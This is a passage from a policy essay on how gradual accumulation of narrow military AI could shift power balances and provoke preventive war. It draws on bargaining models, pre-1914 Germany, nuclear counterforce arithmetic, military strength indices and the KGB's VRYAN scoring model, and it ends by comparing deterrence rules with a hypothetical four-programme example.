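If both states care enough about the future, the declining state prefers to fight when the first amount is larger than the second. That simplifies to

Δ(1 − d) > d

The left side is what the declining state would lose from the shift, and the right side is what both states together would save by avoiding war.

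Suppose the rising state's chance of winning a war is 50% today and will eventually be 80%, a total shift of 0.30, and that war would destroy 10% of what is in dispute. (These figures, and any others in this section without a named source, are hypothetical.) If the whole shift arrives in one step, the left side is 0.30 × 0.9 = 0.27, far above 0.10. The declining state can expect 45% of the original value by fighting and only 28% by waiting, so it fights. It would prefer to wait only if war destroyed more than about 23% of the value.

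Suppose the same shift arrives in ten steps of 0.03, and the declining state considers only the next step each time. The left side is now 0.03 × 0.9 = 0.027, well below 0.10. At the first step the state can keep about 52% by waiting, against 45% by fighting, so it waits. It would fight over one step only if war destroyed less than 3%. It waits nine more times and ends with 28%, although it could have expected 45% by fighting at the start.

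A declining state with more foresight would add up the steps. Krainin (2015) showed that slow but persistent shifts can cause preventive war, sometimes after a delay. Whether they do depends on how much the declining state cares about the distant future. The steps in the table come a year apart. The last two columns give the most the declining state can expect from waiting, averaged over the whole future. A 5% discount means the state values next year's benefits 5% less than this year's.

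| Discount per year | Fight now | Wait, with the shift in one step | Wait, with the shift in ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45% | 32% | 54% |
| 2% | 45% | 29% | 41% |

At a 5% discount rate, the declining state accepts the ten-step shift because the rising state can offer generous terms while it is still fairly weak, and those early years make up much of what the declining state cares about. At 2%, the later years count for more and the same shift leads to war. The threshold is about 2.7%.

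Slow accumulation is therefore safer than a sudden leap, though not completely safe. This makes it attractive to a state that wants to gain dominance without a war. The rival's domestic politics may also help, because a leader who expects to leave office in four years has little reason to start a costly war for the benefit of a successor 20 years from now.

Powell describes a separate cause of war that a long competition would make worse. A state may be able to deter its rival indefinitely, but only by paying for ever more weapons. For example, a state that holds 50% of what is in dispute and spends the equivalent of 12% a year on keeping up has 38% left. If fighting would give it 45%, it is better off fighting. A rival that matched every American advance in drones, networks and targeting might avoid falling behind and still conclude that it could not afford to keep doing so.

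### Salami tactics

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Thomas Schelling, an economist who did much to shape nuclear strategy, described how someone can exploit a rival's reluctance to react to small steps. He imagined a child whose parents have told it not to go into the water. The child sits on the bank with its feet in, then stands up, then wades gradually deeper, and the parents never find a moment when it has clearly disobeyed. Strategists call this salami tactics, because a whole sausage can be eaten in thin slices.

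A formal model by Fearon from 1996, summarised by Powell, supports the idea. Two states bargain over land that also makes its owner stronger, so each concession leads to further demands. Fearon found, contrary to his expectation, that the states never fight as long as small concessions change the military balance only slightly. The state making demands always asks for just enough to leave its opponent indifferent between conceding and fighting.

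But if one concession changes the balance abruptly, as when the ceded land includes a mountain pass, the opponent may fight. On Powell's assumptions, the jump has to be at least d/(1 − d), where d is the share of what is at stake that war would destroy. If war destroys 10%, that is about 11 percentage points. Military AI could produce such a jump without anyone planning it, for example if a new munitions plant removes the last bottleneck on an army's targeting software. A rival might see the plant as just another small gain, so the larger risk is probably that it would notice the jump too late to respond.

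Salami tactics depend on rivals being able to believe that each demand might be the last, and Germany's expansion in the 1930s shows how they can fail. Britain and France accepted a series of growing demands, partly because they did not know where Hitler would stop. After Germany annexed Austria, a senior British official, Alexander Cadogan, was prepared to believe that this "may only be the first step in a German expansion eastwards", but was not certain. By the time Germany had occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, Powell writes, the British government was increasingly confident that satisfying Hitler would take more than it was willing to give. Britain went to war over Poland a few months later.

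That belief is easy to form about narrow military AI, since most programmes have a plausible purpose of their own. An air force orders drones because its neighbours have them, a supply office buys planning software to save money, and an intelligence agency wants to clear its backlog of images. Together these choices could look to a rival like a deliberate strategy, even if no government intended their combined effect.

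Salami tactics also make sabotage less worthwhile. Suppose a rival that carried out sabotage would lose the equivalent of 4% of what is in dispute, through retaliation and lost trade. Sabotage would easily be worthwhile if it stopped a single frontier project that would bring the whole 30-point shift, but not if it stopped only one of ten narrow programmes worth three points each. The rival would have to wreck several at once, and most could recover, because engineers can reinstall software and factories can build more drones. A state that feared MAIM might therefore prefer to spread its effort over many programmes, even if a frontier project would be faster.

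### Shifts that rivals cannot observe well

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that a state may be able to stop a threatening project without fighting if it sees the project early enough. They hold that the power shifts most likely to cause war come from decisions to invest in weapons, above all nuclear weapons, and not from economic growth. A rival that could observe the investment perfectly could deter it by threatening to attack before the weapons were ready. When the investment is hard to observe, one state may be tempted to invest in secret, and the other may attack on suspicion alone. Their leading example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which was meant to stop weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

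*Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, a Political Violence at a Glance post about Monteiro and Debs's work, contrasts gradual economic growth with a decision to build nuclear weapons. In the 1980s the West German and Japanese economies grew quickly relative to the American one, but the shift was gradual and the United States never considered either country a security threat. Iran's economy was not gaining on America's, yet an Iranian decision to build nuclear weapons would transform relations between the two countries. Monteiro and Debs's later *An Economic Theory of War* (2018) describes economic shifts large and rapid enough to cause preventive war as exceedingly rare.

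Narrow military AI has features of both kinds. Governments decide to buy it, as they decide to build nuclear weapons, but the gains arrive gradually and depend heavily on civilian industry. Rivals can also see only part of it, because an overnight software update may change what drones can do without changing how they look.

A rival could have reason to attack even if it thinks a large shift in power is unlikely. Suppose it believes that its opponent is either standing still or about to gain the 30-point advantage in one step. If war destroys 10% of what is in dispute, Powell's condition implies that the rival should attack once it puts the chance of the large shift above about 37%. An attack at that threshold would be a mistake nearly two times in three. Better intelligence would prevent many of these mistakes, but it would also make the rival more confident in attacking when the threat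 was real.

Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, doubts that states could reliably tell when a rival was nearing a tipping point in developing superintelligent AI. She argues that developers often cannot explain what their models do, companies keep the details private, and a new system's military value depends on how well an armed force adopts it. The last point especially matters for a combined lead, because even the leader may not know how much its tools add to one another until it uses them in war.

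IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* expects less uncertainty. It treats China as a competent intelligence power and argues that American projects probably lack the security to stop it from following their technical progress. That would help China track general models, many of which the military also uses, but it would reveal less about military training and doctrine. China might also lose this access as AI companies improve their cyber defences.

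Gradual change may also lengthen the most dangerous period. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the risk of miscalculation is greatest during a long period when nobody knows what rivals can do. Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that leaders act on what they believe a technology can do, whether or not they are right. Both are writing about AGI, but their arguments apply at least as well to an accumulation of narrow tools, because no single test or launch would settle who was ahead.

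### Russian railways and the German case for war

Russia's recovery before 1914 is the best-known example of a slow shift that encouraged arguments for war. After losing to Japan in 1905, Russia rebuilt its army and used French loans to extend its railways towards its western border. In summer 1914, the tsar approved a programme to add about 470,000 men to the peacetime army by 1917.

The railways worried German planners as much as the soldiers did. Germany expected to fight France and Russia together, and it planned to defeat France in about six weeks while Russia was still assembling its forces. If railways let Russia mobilise faster, Germany would have less time to defeat France. A common estimate is that by 1917 the Russian army would have needed only about 18 days to mobilise, a few days more than the German army.

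Railways are a good historical counterpart to logistics software. They carry grain and passengers as well as troops, so a neighbour would find it hard to demand that a country stop building them. But German planners considered Russia's railways together with its larger army and its alliance with France, and asked how all three would affect their own war plan. Soviet theorists later assessed American precision weapons in much the same way.

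In spring 1914 the chief of the German general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, told the foreign minister, Gottlieb von Jagow, that Russia would finish arming in two or three years and that Germany should fight before then. The evidence for the conversation is an account Jagow wrote later. Fearon concludes that fear of Russia's growth was one reason German leaders were willing to risk a general war. Even if Russia never attacked, it could have pursued a more aggressive policy in the Balkans and endangered Austria-Hungary, Germany's main ally. Russia could have promised restraint, but Fearon thinks such a promise would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing.

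Historians disagree about how much the fear of Russia mattered. In the 1960s Fritz Fischer argued that German leaders wanted war and used the crisis of July 1914 to bring it about. The political scientist Jack Levy, citing Fischer, writes that they wanted to block Russia's rise but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first, so that it would take the blame. Fischer's critic Gerhard Ritter saw German leaders as mainly defensive and badly mistaken about the risks. Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) spreads responsibility across several governments. Fearon notes that German leaders seem to have hoped at the start of the crisis that Russia would stay out. He therefore doubts that preventive motives produced the war by themselves, though they probably made Germany more willing to risk it.

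The German forecast may also have been too gloomy. In August 1914 Russia invaded East Prussia sooner than German planners had expected, but one of its armies was almost completely destroyed at Tannenberg. Russia had mobilised faster, but its commanders did not cooperate and its radio messages were not secret. A rival that judged American AI mainly by what the United States had bought could similarly overestimate it.

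A gradual shift can become urgent once a rival can name the date by which its own strategy will fail. Russia had been growing stronger for years, but German alarm focused on 1917, when the Russian programmes would be complete and Germany's plan against France might no longer work. The Pentagon has also set a public target date, October 2027, for its Autonomous Warfare Command, though a new headquarters would threaten China's plans far less than Russia's railways threatened Germany's.

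### What conventional superiority is worth against nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons would have changed the calculation for Germany and Russia in 1914. If a war would destroy half of what is in dispute, Powell's condition requires Δ to be greater than 1, which is impossible because a chance of winning cannot rise by more than 100 percentage points. So no shift, however large or sudden, would justify an all-out preventive war between two states that could devastate each other. This protects a state with a lead in military AI from attack, but it also limits what that state can do with its lead.

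In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that AI will not remove this limit. He uses "AGI" broadly enough to include present-day systems, so his argument also covers narrow military AI. Until 1945, a state had to defeat its enemy's army before it could threaten to destroy the enemy's country. Nuclear weapons let even the losing side threaten that destruction. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. It has not given up its nuclear programme despite America's huge advantage in weapons and wealth.

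Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. If a government thinks a nuclear war would be 100 times as bad as gaining an island would be good, it should accept a risk of at most 1% to gain the island. With better drones and targeting, it could win the battle for the island, but its limit would still be 1%. The losing side could still raise the risk to 2%, and would be more likely to do so if it cared more about the outcome.

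Conventional superiority keeps much of its value in smaller disputes. Nuclear threats over minor interests are hard to believe, and both the United States in Vietnam and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan accepted defeat without using nuclear weapons. Fearon expects that whoever first exploits AI on the battlefield may be able to seize marginal territory or stop others from seizing it. He compares this to Azerbaijan's early use of drones, which helped it take Nagorno-Karabakh from Armenian forces that had no nuclear weapons. Taiwan is a harder case because both China and the United States have nuclear weapons and strong reasons to care about the island. One side's advantage in the opening battle there could force the other to decide whether to raise the risk of nuclear war.

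A state with decisive superiority could therefore win every conventional battle against China or Russia and still be unable to occupy the country or overthrow its government.

### How the nuclear limit could weaken

All of this assumes that enough of a rival's nuclear weapons would survive an attack. In 2017 Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that more accurate weapons and better sensors were already making nuclear forces easier to find and destroy. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI to go further, but they describe the possibilities in only a few sentences. A simple calculation shows how several improvements could combine. If a rival has N nuclear missiles, the number that would reach the attacker's territory after a first strike is roughly

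N × (1 − share found × share of those destroyed) × (1 − share of survivors intercepted)

Suppose a rival has 200 missiles, and an attacker can find half of them, destroy 80% of those it finds and intercept 10% of the 120 that survive. Then 108 get through. The table shows what happens if the attacker improves its tracking, strikes and missile defence.

| Attacker's improvement | Missiles that get through |
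|---|---|
| None | 108 |
| Tracking finds 90% | 50 |
| Strikes destroy 90% of missiles found | 99 |
| Defence intercepts 50% of survivors | 60 |
| All three | 19 |

No single improvement reduces retaliation below 50 missiles, but together they remove more than four-fifths of it. Much of this reduction could come from tolerated applications. Programs that find conventional launchers can also search for nuclear ones, and accurate conventional missiles can destroy many of the same targets. An attacker might be more willing to use conventional missiles, since it would avoid being the first to use a nuclear weapon. Cyberattacks on a rival's communications could delay its orders to retaliate.

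Nineteen nuclear explosions would still be a catastrophe for any country. Even if the attacker found 95% of the missiles, destroyed 95% of those and intercepted 90% of the survivors, it should expect about two to get through. It could not be confident in that estimate because, as Fearon points out, a disarming strike requires thousands of steps to work together the first time, and nobody can rehearse it under real conditions. If the steps share a hidden flaw, 60 missiles could get through instead of two.

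The rival would also respond. It could build more missiles, add decoys, keep some bombers in the air or move its launchers at random. Russia's concern about American missile defences seems to have contributed to its development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that such defences cannot stop. Fearon mentions a suggestion that countries worried about submarine tracking could base missile submarines in large inland lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal. A state could even hide small nuclear weapons inside an enemy's territory before a war. These measures would bring dangers such as accidents and theft, but most would take less time than building a reliable defence against them.

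On balance, Fearon's argument is more convincing for a well-prepared nuclear power. Nearly everything in the attack has to work, because the defender needs only a few weapons to survive. The case for erosion is stronger against a state with a small arsenal, few submarines and poor communications, and it is strongest shortly after an attacker's breakthrough, before the defender has adapted.

That short period could also change when a rival has reason to act. While the rival's nuclear forces are secure, years of growth in its opponent's conventional lead may add only a little to what the opponent can demand. If those forces became vulnerable, the opponent could suddenly use its whole lead to back its demands. The slow accumulation would then end in the kind of large, rapid shift that leads to war in Powell's model, and the rival would feel the most pressure to act just before its deterrent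 failed. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, warns that a state in this position may feel an overwhelming need to strike first.

Past governments have usually held back. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. A state whose deterrent was weakening today would have an additional reason to hold back, because its opponent could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The weakening state could also probably restore its deterrent for much less than the cost of a war. Fearon considers a planned first strike unlikely for similar reasons. He worries more about a crisis in which two states are already close to war and each fears that the other will strike first. Better tracking and missile defence would increase that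 fear on the weaker side, even if the stronger side did not intend to attack.

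## Measuring a state's total military AI strength

A state that fears falling behind has to estimate the size of the gap, and any deterrence regime that tried to limit an aggregate advantage would have to do the same. To express that estimate as one number, analysts need a list of things to count, a weight for each, a rule for combining them and a check against the results of real wars.

BICC's *GMI 2025* (2025), a militarisation index from a German research institute, scores countries on a list of weighted indicators. Military spending as a share of the economy has a weight of 5, heavy weapons relative to population 4, and reservists relative to population 2. Because the weights are public, a critic can change them and see which countries change rank. But the index measures how large armed forces are relative to their society, so a small country with many conscripts can score above a great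 power. An index of military AI strength would need its own indicators and a reason for each weight.

The hardest part of measuring a state's total military AI strength is checking the measure against the outcomes of wars, because great powers rarely fight each other. The war in Ukraine is a thorough test of drones and jamming, but it offers little evidence about supplying an army across an ocean.

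### Adding scores and multiplying them

Suppose analysts score two forces out of ten on four activities. Figures in this section without a named source are hypothetical. One index is the average of a force's four scores. The other is their geometric mean, which is the fourth root of their product.

| | Drones | Targeting | Network defence | Supply | Average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
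| Force A | 9 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 7.0 | 5.2 |
| Force B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

Force A leads on the average, but Force B leads on the geometric mean, because multiplying the scores lets A's poor supply reduce the value of its other strengths. If A then raises its supply score from 1 to 2, its average rises only to 7.25, but its geometric mean rises to 6.2, which puts it ahead of B. A rival would record this as a small gain by the leading force if it used the average, but as a change of leader if it used the geometric mean.

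Whether to add or multiply advantages depends on the activity. Drones and missiles can partly substitute for each other, so it makes sense to add their contributions. Targeting and supply affect what all the weapons can achieve, so analysts should multiply by them. The United Nations made a similar choice in 2010, when it switched its Human Development Index from an arithmetic mean to a geometric mean so that high incomes could no longer fully make up for poor health.

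Weights can also reverse a ranking. With equal weights, supply counts for 25% of the average and A leads, but B leads if supply counts for more than 37.5%. Multiplying scores also requires that zero mean no capability at all. Adding three points to all eight scores leaves the gap between the averages unchanged, but it puts A ahead on the geometric mean, by 9.1 to 9.0. An invented ten-point scale for "quality of training" has no natural zero, so part of the ranking would come from how analysts set the scale.

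### What a rival can observe

The table lists six things that analysts might count.

| Indicator | What a rival can observe | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | Budgets, contract awards, new factories | Secret programmes, price differences, waste |
| Computing capacity | Datacentres, their power supply, chip imports | How much serves the military, and how efficient the models are |
| Drone output | Factories, imported parts, wreckage, launches | Guidance software, hidden stocks, trained crews |
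| Exercises | Units taking part, radio traffic, time between stages | Methods kept back for war, and results against a real enemy |
| Software fielded | Contract notices, user numbers, soldiers' accounts | Which version units have, and whether they trust it |
| Speed of targeting | In wartime, the delay between a target's appearance and a strike | Accuracy, and speed against an enemy who hides better |

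Spending is the easiest of these measures to find, but it is also among the most misleading. A state that pays twice as much as its rival for the same drone looks twice as strong on this measure. Individual contracts are more informative. CSET has studied 2,857 notices of AI-related defence contracts that China published in 2023 and 2024, along with thousands of requests for proposals from its armed forces. A request shows what a military wants and, often, what it still lacks. But a contract notice does not show whether the product worked, and a government can stop publishing notices once it learns that foreigners are reading them.

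*AI Sovereignty* (2026) proposes measuring national power in AI agents in the way analysts measure air power, by counting aircraft of each generation. The measure would combine a country's computing power, in zettaFLOPS (one is a thousand billion billion calculations a second), with the number and recency of its frontier models. A separate figure between 0 and 1 would show how much of this the country could supply for itself. The measure suits tools that run on large general models, but a drone's small vision program would barely count towards it, even though it might matter more in battle.

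More computing power also does not guarantee better results. Goldman and Grossman point out that small specialised models found some of the same serious software flaws as Anthropic's Mythos. Their framework for military AI has four components (data, models, computing infrastructure and operations), and satellite images show little besides the infrastructure. Even civilian models are hard to compare. A security researcher quoted in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* warns that China runs models it has not released, so its gap with the United States could be smaller or larger than public tests suggest.

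Targeting speed comes closest to measuring what an army can do, but a rival can rarely observe it in peacetime. The nearest substitute is watching military exercises. Several exercises over a few years could show a rival whether the units involved are getting faster, though the exercises may be scripted.

### When an update changes a weapon's worth

Software can greatly increase a weapon's value without changing its appearance. Even before computers, a simple rule could do the same. In the Second World War, British controllers directed fighters towards German bombers using a geometric rule called the Tizzy angle, which required no visible change to the fighters. According to Goldman and Grossman, it raised the interception rate to about 90% when the controllers knew the bombers' altitude.

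Drones that keep heading for a target after losing their radio link are a modern case. They lock onto a patch of the camera's picture, a technique that dates from the 1970s but for decades was found only in expensive weapons. If an update raised the hit rate of 1,000 stored drones from 15% to 75%, roughly the change that one estimate from Ukraine implies, expected hits would rise from 150 to 750, but a rival counting the drones would see no change.

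A drone's hardware still limits how much a software update can improve it. An update cannot add a missing camera or make a slow processor run a demanding program. Engineers who examine a captured drone can therefore estimate the best software it could run, which gives them an upper bound on its performance. Analysts would do better to report a range up to this bound than to assume that the drone will always perform as it did when they last saw it. The drone's value can also fall without any visible change, for example when the enemy adopts a new kind of camouflage.

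When strength is the product of several factors, small errors in estimating each factor compound. If analysts may be wrong by 20% about each of four factors, their estimate of the product could be anywhere from 41% to 207% of the true value. In the worst case, they would overrate one of two equal forces and underrate the other, making the first look five times as strong. Errors in different directions usually cancel in part, but a rival that has hidden one capability has probably tried to hide the others too, which would tend to push the errors in the same direction.

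### Indices of national power and Beckley's criticism

Political scientists have tried for decades to reduce national power to a single number. The best-known attempt, the Composite Index of National Capability, averages a country's shares of the world's population, urban population, soldiers, military spending, energy use, and iron and steel production. By this measure, China overtook the United States in the 1990s, when China's armed forces were far weaker.

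In *The Power of Nations* (2018), the political scientist Michael Beckley argues that such indices count a country's resources without subtracting what it must spend to feed, govern and protect its people. China's economy was much larger than Britain's during the First Opium War of 1839–42, but most of its output went on keeping its population alive, and Britain won. Beckley proposes multiplying a country's total output by its output per person. On that measure, a state of 50 million people with an output of 100 scores about eight times as high as a state of 600 million people with an output of 120. He found that this method identified the winners of past wars and disputes more often than the standard measures did.

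Beckley's alternative is still a single number, so he objects mainly to counting gross resources. His reasoning applies well to military AI. A state with 10,000 interceptor drones that needs 6,000 to guard its own refineries and power stations has only 4,000 to send elsewhere. But his formula would not help a rival track a build-up, because national output changes slowly and is only weakly related to what the latest software can do.

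Broad indices can also hide a military change almost completely. Conventional military capability makes up 17.5% of the index behind the Lowy Institute's *Military capability* (2026). A country that gained ten points out of 100 on that measure would gain less than two points overall, and a fall in its diplomatic or economic score could cancel that. The *Military Capability Assessment Matrix* from Janes, a defence intelligence company, focuses more closely on military capability. It rates seven kinds, including air defence and logistics, on land, in the air and at sea, and covers doctrine, organisation and training as well as equipment. A rival could use such a grid to see where an opponent was improving, without first deciding how to weight air defence against tanks.

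### Net assessment under Andrew Marshall

The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which Andrew Marshall ran from 1973 until 2015 after more than two decades at RAND, went further in this direction. *Casting Net Assessment* (Schutte, 2015) describes him as a strategist who drew on many disciplines and focused particularly on how organisations behave. His office produced separate assessments of areas such as the nuclear balance, the navies and the forces facing each other in Europe. Each examined long-term trends, important differences between the two sides and what analysts did not know. Marshall also wanted to know how Soviet planners judged the same balance, because deterrence depends on the opponent's estimate.

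A workshop that RAND held for him in May 1976 shows the method in practice. *Workshop on Asymmetries in Exploiting Technology as Related to the U.S.-Soviet Competition* (deLeon and Digby, 1976) collects four of its papers. The organisers assumed that both countries' military resources would stay fairly constant, so the side that turned its resources into fighting strength more efficiently would pull ahead. They invited 32 people, including retired commanders, officials and specialists on the Soviet Union. The participants split into panels, which all answered the same questions about how well the two countries would use new technology.

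A paper by the historian Robert Love covered the decline of British naval aviation between the world wars. A 1922 treaty allowed Britain as much aircraft-carrier tonnage as the United States and two-thirds more than Japan, so an index of permitted tonnage would have missed the effect of Britain's divided control of naval aviation. In another paper, J. A. Stockfisch considered treating military strength as a production function, a formula that converts inputs such as money and equipment into an output. He found that the politics and economics of buying weapons undermined the idea, which is a serious problem for computing military AI strength from budgets and chips.

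A net assessment of military AI would start from a particular war. Analysts might ask whether China could land an army on Taiwan and keep it supplied while American forces attacked its ships. American targeting software might matter most in the first week, and Chinese drone production in the third month. The assessment would judge each phase separately and give reasons. A better supply plan would count only where supply was the bottleneck.

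This approach relies on the skill and honesty of a few people. Two teams can reach different conclusions from the same evidence, and secrecy makes their record hard to check. The approach also produces no figure that one government could show another to prove that a limit had been crossed. But rivals can learn the method. Schutte quotes General Chen Zhou, the main author of several Chinese defence white papers, as saying that Chinese officers translated everything Marshall wrote.

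### Comparisons published in 2026

The *Global Military AI Tracker* (2026) covers 73 countries, not including the United States and China. It lists publicly documented contracts, suppliers, domestic programmes and official policies, and separates general models from narrow military AI, but it does not score strength. All 73 countries have some documented military AI activity and 54 have a relevant strategy or policy, so checking only whether a country has these does little to distinguish it from the others. The tracker is more useful for finding which companies supply which armies.

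*《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布* (刘, 2026) reports on a general AI index in which a Chinese government institute and Peking University score 46 countries on 41 indicators. The index covers research, resources, industry and international cooperation but has no military component. The United States scores 78.44 and China 60.49, and the gap has narrowed from 22.02 points for 2023 to 17.95 for 2025. The institute also calculates that leading Chinese models use training computation 30.4% more efficiently than American ones. If that is right, comparing computing capacity alone would exaggerate the American lead.

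*Who Can Change Course?* (2026) notes that an index from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, scores 38 countries on five components but does not include China. The index therefore cannot be used to compare the two main rivals, the United States and China. Brookings' *Who holds the advantage?* gives no scores and instead asks three experts in which areas the American or the Chinese military is ahead. This is much closer to net assessment, though it covers the whole military balance, of which AI is only a part.

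### The KGB's computer model

The Soviet Union once built an aggregate measure of national strength and set a threshold on it that signaled danger. The main public source is *The Soviet "War Scare"*, a 1990 review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The US government declassified it in 2015 with some passages removed.

The KGB, the Soviet intelligence and security service, developed the model in the mid-1970s. The agency reportedly told the Politburo, the country's top political committee, that it could no longer assess the balance with the United States without a computer. The model went into use in 1979 under the name VRYAN, from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack". It held 40,000 weighted items, reportedly chosen from the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 employees entered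 new data, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on labour, natural resources and currency reserves.

The program set the combined power of the United States at 100 and expressed Soviet power as a percentage of it. According to the Board, the KGB read the scores as follows:

| Soviet score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe from an American first strike |
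| 45 | The calculated score in 1984 |
| Below 40 | Dangerously inferior |

Results reportedly went to the Politburo once a month. If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. The review also mentions a pre-emptive Soviet attack within a few weeks of the score falling below 40, but censors removed the words before this statement, so readers cannot tell who made it or how firmly. The Board found no connection between the model and military plans, and wrote that its influence on the Politburo was "not clear". The Board had not seen the individual data items, and it qualified several of its claims with "reportedly".

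KGB analysts believed that the United States might attack if it ever achieved decisive overall superiority, so they treated a falling score as a warning of war. But the score could fall for harmless reasons. If Soviet power stayed constant while American power grew by a third, a score of 60 would drop to 45, even if all the American growth came from civilian industry. Small errors could also lower the score. If the true score was 45, overestimating American power by an eighth would have produced a reading of 40.

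The score also mixed overall strength with the ability to retaliate, so a leader who saw only the figure of 45 would not have learned how much damage Soviet forces could still do after a surprise attack. American simulations for the review suggested that they could have delivered about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads that their war plans required. Those roughly 1,500 warheads would still have devastated the United States.

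The model was part of a wider alarm. According to *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer 1997), a study for the CIA, the KGB's foreign intelligence directorate used a computer program developed several years earlier to prepare an estimate of world trends in early 1981. That year Soviet intelligence services went on alert for signs of an American surprise attack. Fischer thinks that calling the Soviet fears genuine is closer to the truth than calling them propaganda.

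American intelligence took years to reach a similar view. In its 1984 estimates, it denied that Soviet leaders saw a real danger of imminent war. In December 1987 it still judged that the top leaders, on the whole, had not seen a surprise attack as a serious prospect. It accepted the reports about VRYAN as reliable in a 1988 estimate, but the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board complained that this conclusion was buried in an annex few policymakers would see. The Board concluded that important Soviet leaders had genuinely feared an American drive for superiority that might lead to a nuclear strike.

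Historians disagree most about Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. A 2021 article in War on the Rocks argues against several writers who think the exercise brought the superpowers close to war, including one who blames computer models. Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn't* uses archives from former Soviet allies to argue that the warning project, which he calls RYaN, was still in the research stage. A month before the exercise, the head of KGB foreign intelligence told East German colleagues that the fundamental decisions had yet to be made. Officials did not settle the final list of 292 warning signs until 1986. The signs included full car parks at government buildings, blood drives and the mass slaughter of livestock. The East German spy chief Markus Wolf considered the project a waste of time.

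In *Article Review 1024*, Torigian (2021) finds Miles convincing and warns against relying on American documents to learn what Soviet leaders thought. The Board's review is open to this criticism, though it drew partly on a KGB defector. Still, the 292 signs were meant to detect preparations for an attack, while the percentage score compared the two countries' overall strength, so the KGB could have been calculating the score in 1983 even if the warning system was unfinished. The evidence that a scoring model existed is therefore stronger than the evidence that it influenced any decision.

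Yuri Andropov, who led the KGB until 1982 and then the country, seems to have interpreted American strength differently from the model's designers. In July 1981 he told the East German security chief that the United States was preparing for war but unwilling to start one. He thought it wanted superiority so that it could "declare checkmate against us without starting a war". A lead in conventional forces could also bring the kind of pressure Andropov feared, but the KGB's score had no separate threshold for that pressure.

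## What a deterrence regime could watch and punish

The KGB's computer model had a danger line at a score of 40, but that line could not have deterred the United States, because American intelligence took years to accept that the model existed. To deter a rival from accumulating a lead in military AI, a government would have to decide what it would act against and make that known. It could choose among three broad rules. Under a project rule, it would act against any single programme that was dangerous enough by itself, as in the MAIM proposal for frontier projects. Under a total rule, it would act once its rival's combined strength passed a set level. Under a combination rule, it would act only when several programmes together were about to remove its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons or to sabotage a frontier project.

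### One state, four programmes

Suppose two states start with equal conventional forces. One of them, the builder, spends five years on the four programmes in the table. Its rival has 100 nuclear missiles on mobile launchers. All the figures are hypothetical.

| Programme | What it improves | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence fusion | Share of the rival's launchers the builder can find | 40% | 52% |
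| Logistics software | Share of those found that it can attack before they move | 50% | 65% |
| Drones | Share of those attacked that it destroys | 50% | 65% |
| Cyber defence | Share of cyberattacks on its AI projects that it stops | 40% | 52% |

Each of the four programmes improves its own measure by 30%. If each also made the builder's conventional forces 30% stronger and the gains multiplied, the builder would be about 2.9 times (1.3⁴) as strong as before.

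Under the project rule, the rival threatens to act against any programme that would raise the builder's strength by at least 50%. The rival estimates that each programme adds between 20% and 40%, so it can be confident that none reaches the threshold. The builder therefore complies without changing its programmes, and their combined gains nearly triple its strength.

Under the total rule, the rival threatens to act if the builder becomes 2.5 times as strong as before. The builder has passed that level, but the rival cannot be sure, because its estimates of the four gains are consistent with any total from 2.1 to 3.8 times. The builder could comply by cancelling any one programme, which would leave it 2.2 times as strong as before, or by holding each gain to 25%, which would leave it 2.4 times as strong. But the rival cannot tell a 25% gain from a 30% gain, so it might punish a builder that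 had complied.

To apply the combination rule, suppose the rival wants at least 30 missiles to survive a first strike and at least a one-in-three chance of stopping a frontier project by cyberattack. The programmes have raised the number of missiles a first strike would destroy from ten to 22. That would leave 78, and a cyberattack would still have a 48% chance of success. Both figures are above the rival's minimums, so it has no reason to act. Even if it has underestimated each of the three shares behind the missile figure by ten percentage points, 65 missiles would survive.

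If the builder repeats all four improvements over the next five years and the rival does not improve, the builder becomes about 8.2 times as strong as it was at the start, well above the 5.3-to-1 ratio needed for decisive superiority. Yet 52 missiles would still survive a first strike, so the part of the combination rule that protects nuclear retaliation would allow the builder to dominate any conventional war. The part that protects sabotage would now require action, because cyberattacks would succeed only 32% of the time.

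A missile defence that stopped half the surviving missiles would cut the number getting through from 52 to 26, below the rival's minimum. Errors would then matter much more. If each of the three shares could be ten points too high or too low, anywhere from 15 to 34 missiles could get through.

| | Project rule | Total rule | Combination rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | Nothing | The combined gain, within five years | Cyber defence, within ten years, or an added missile defence |
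| How sure the rival can be | Very sure | Unsure, because the limit lies inside its margin of error | Sure at first, but less so near the minimum |
| What it could strike | One named project | Factories, servers and bases across the armed forces | Missile-defence sites, but hardly anything that would undo a software patch |
| How the builder could comply | Keep each programme below the limit | Cancel or trim any programme, though it could not easily prove it | Give up one essential part, such as missile defence |

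The builder might also reach the minimum much sooner. An OpenAI paper on international security describes a scenario in which AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold by 2030. Submarines that a navy expected to keep hidden for decades could then become easy to find within a few years.

### The dispute over red lines

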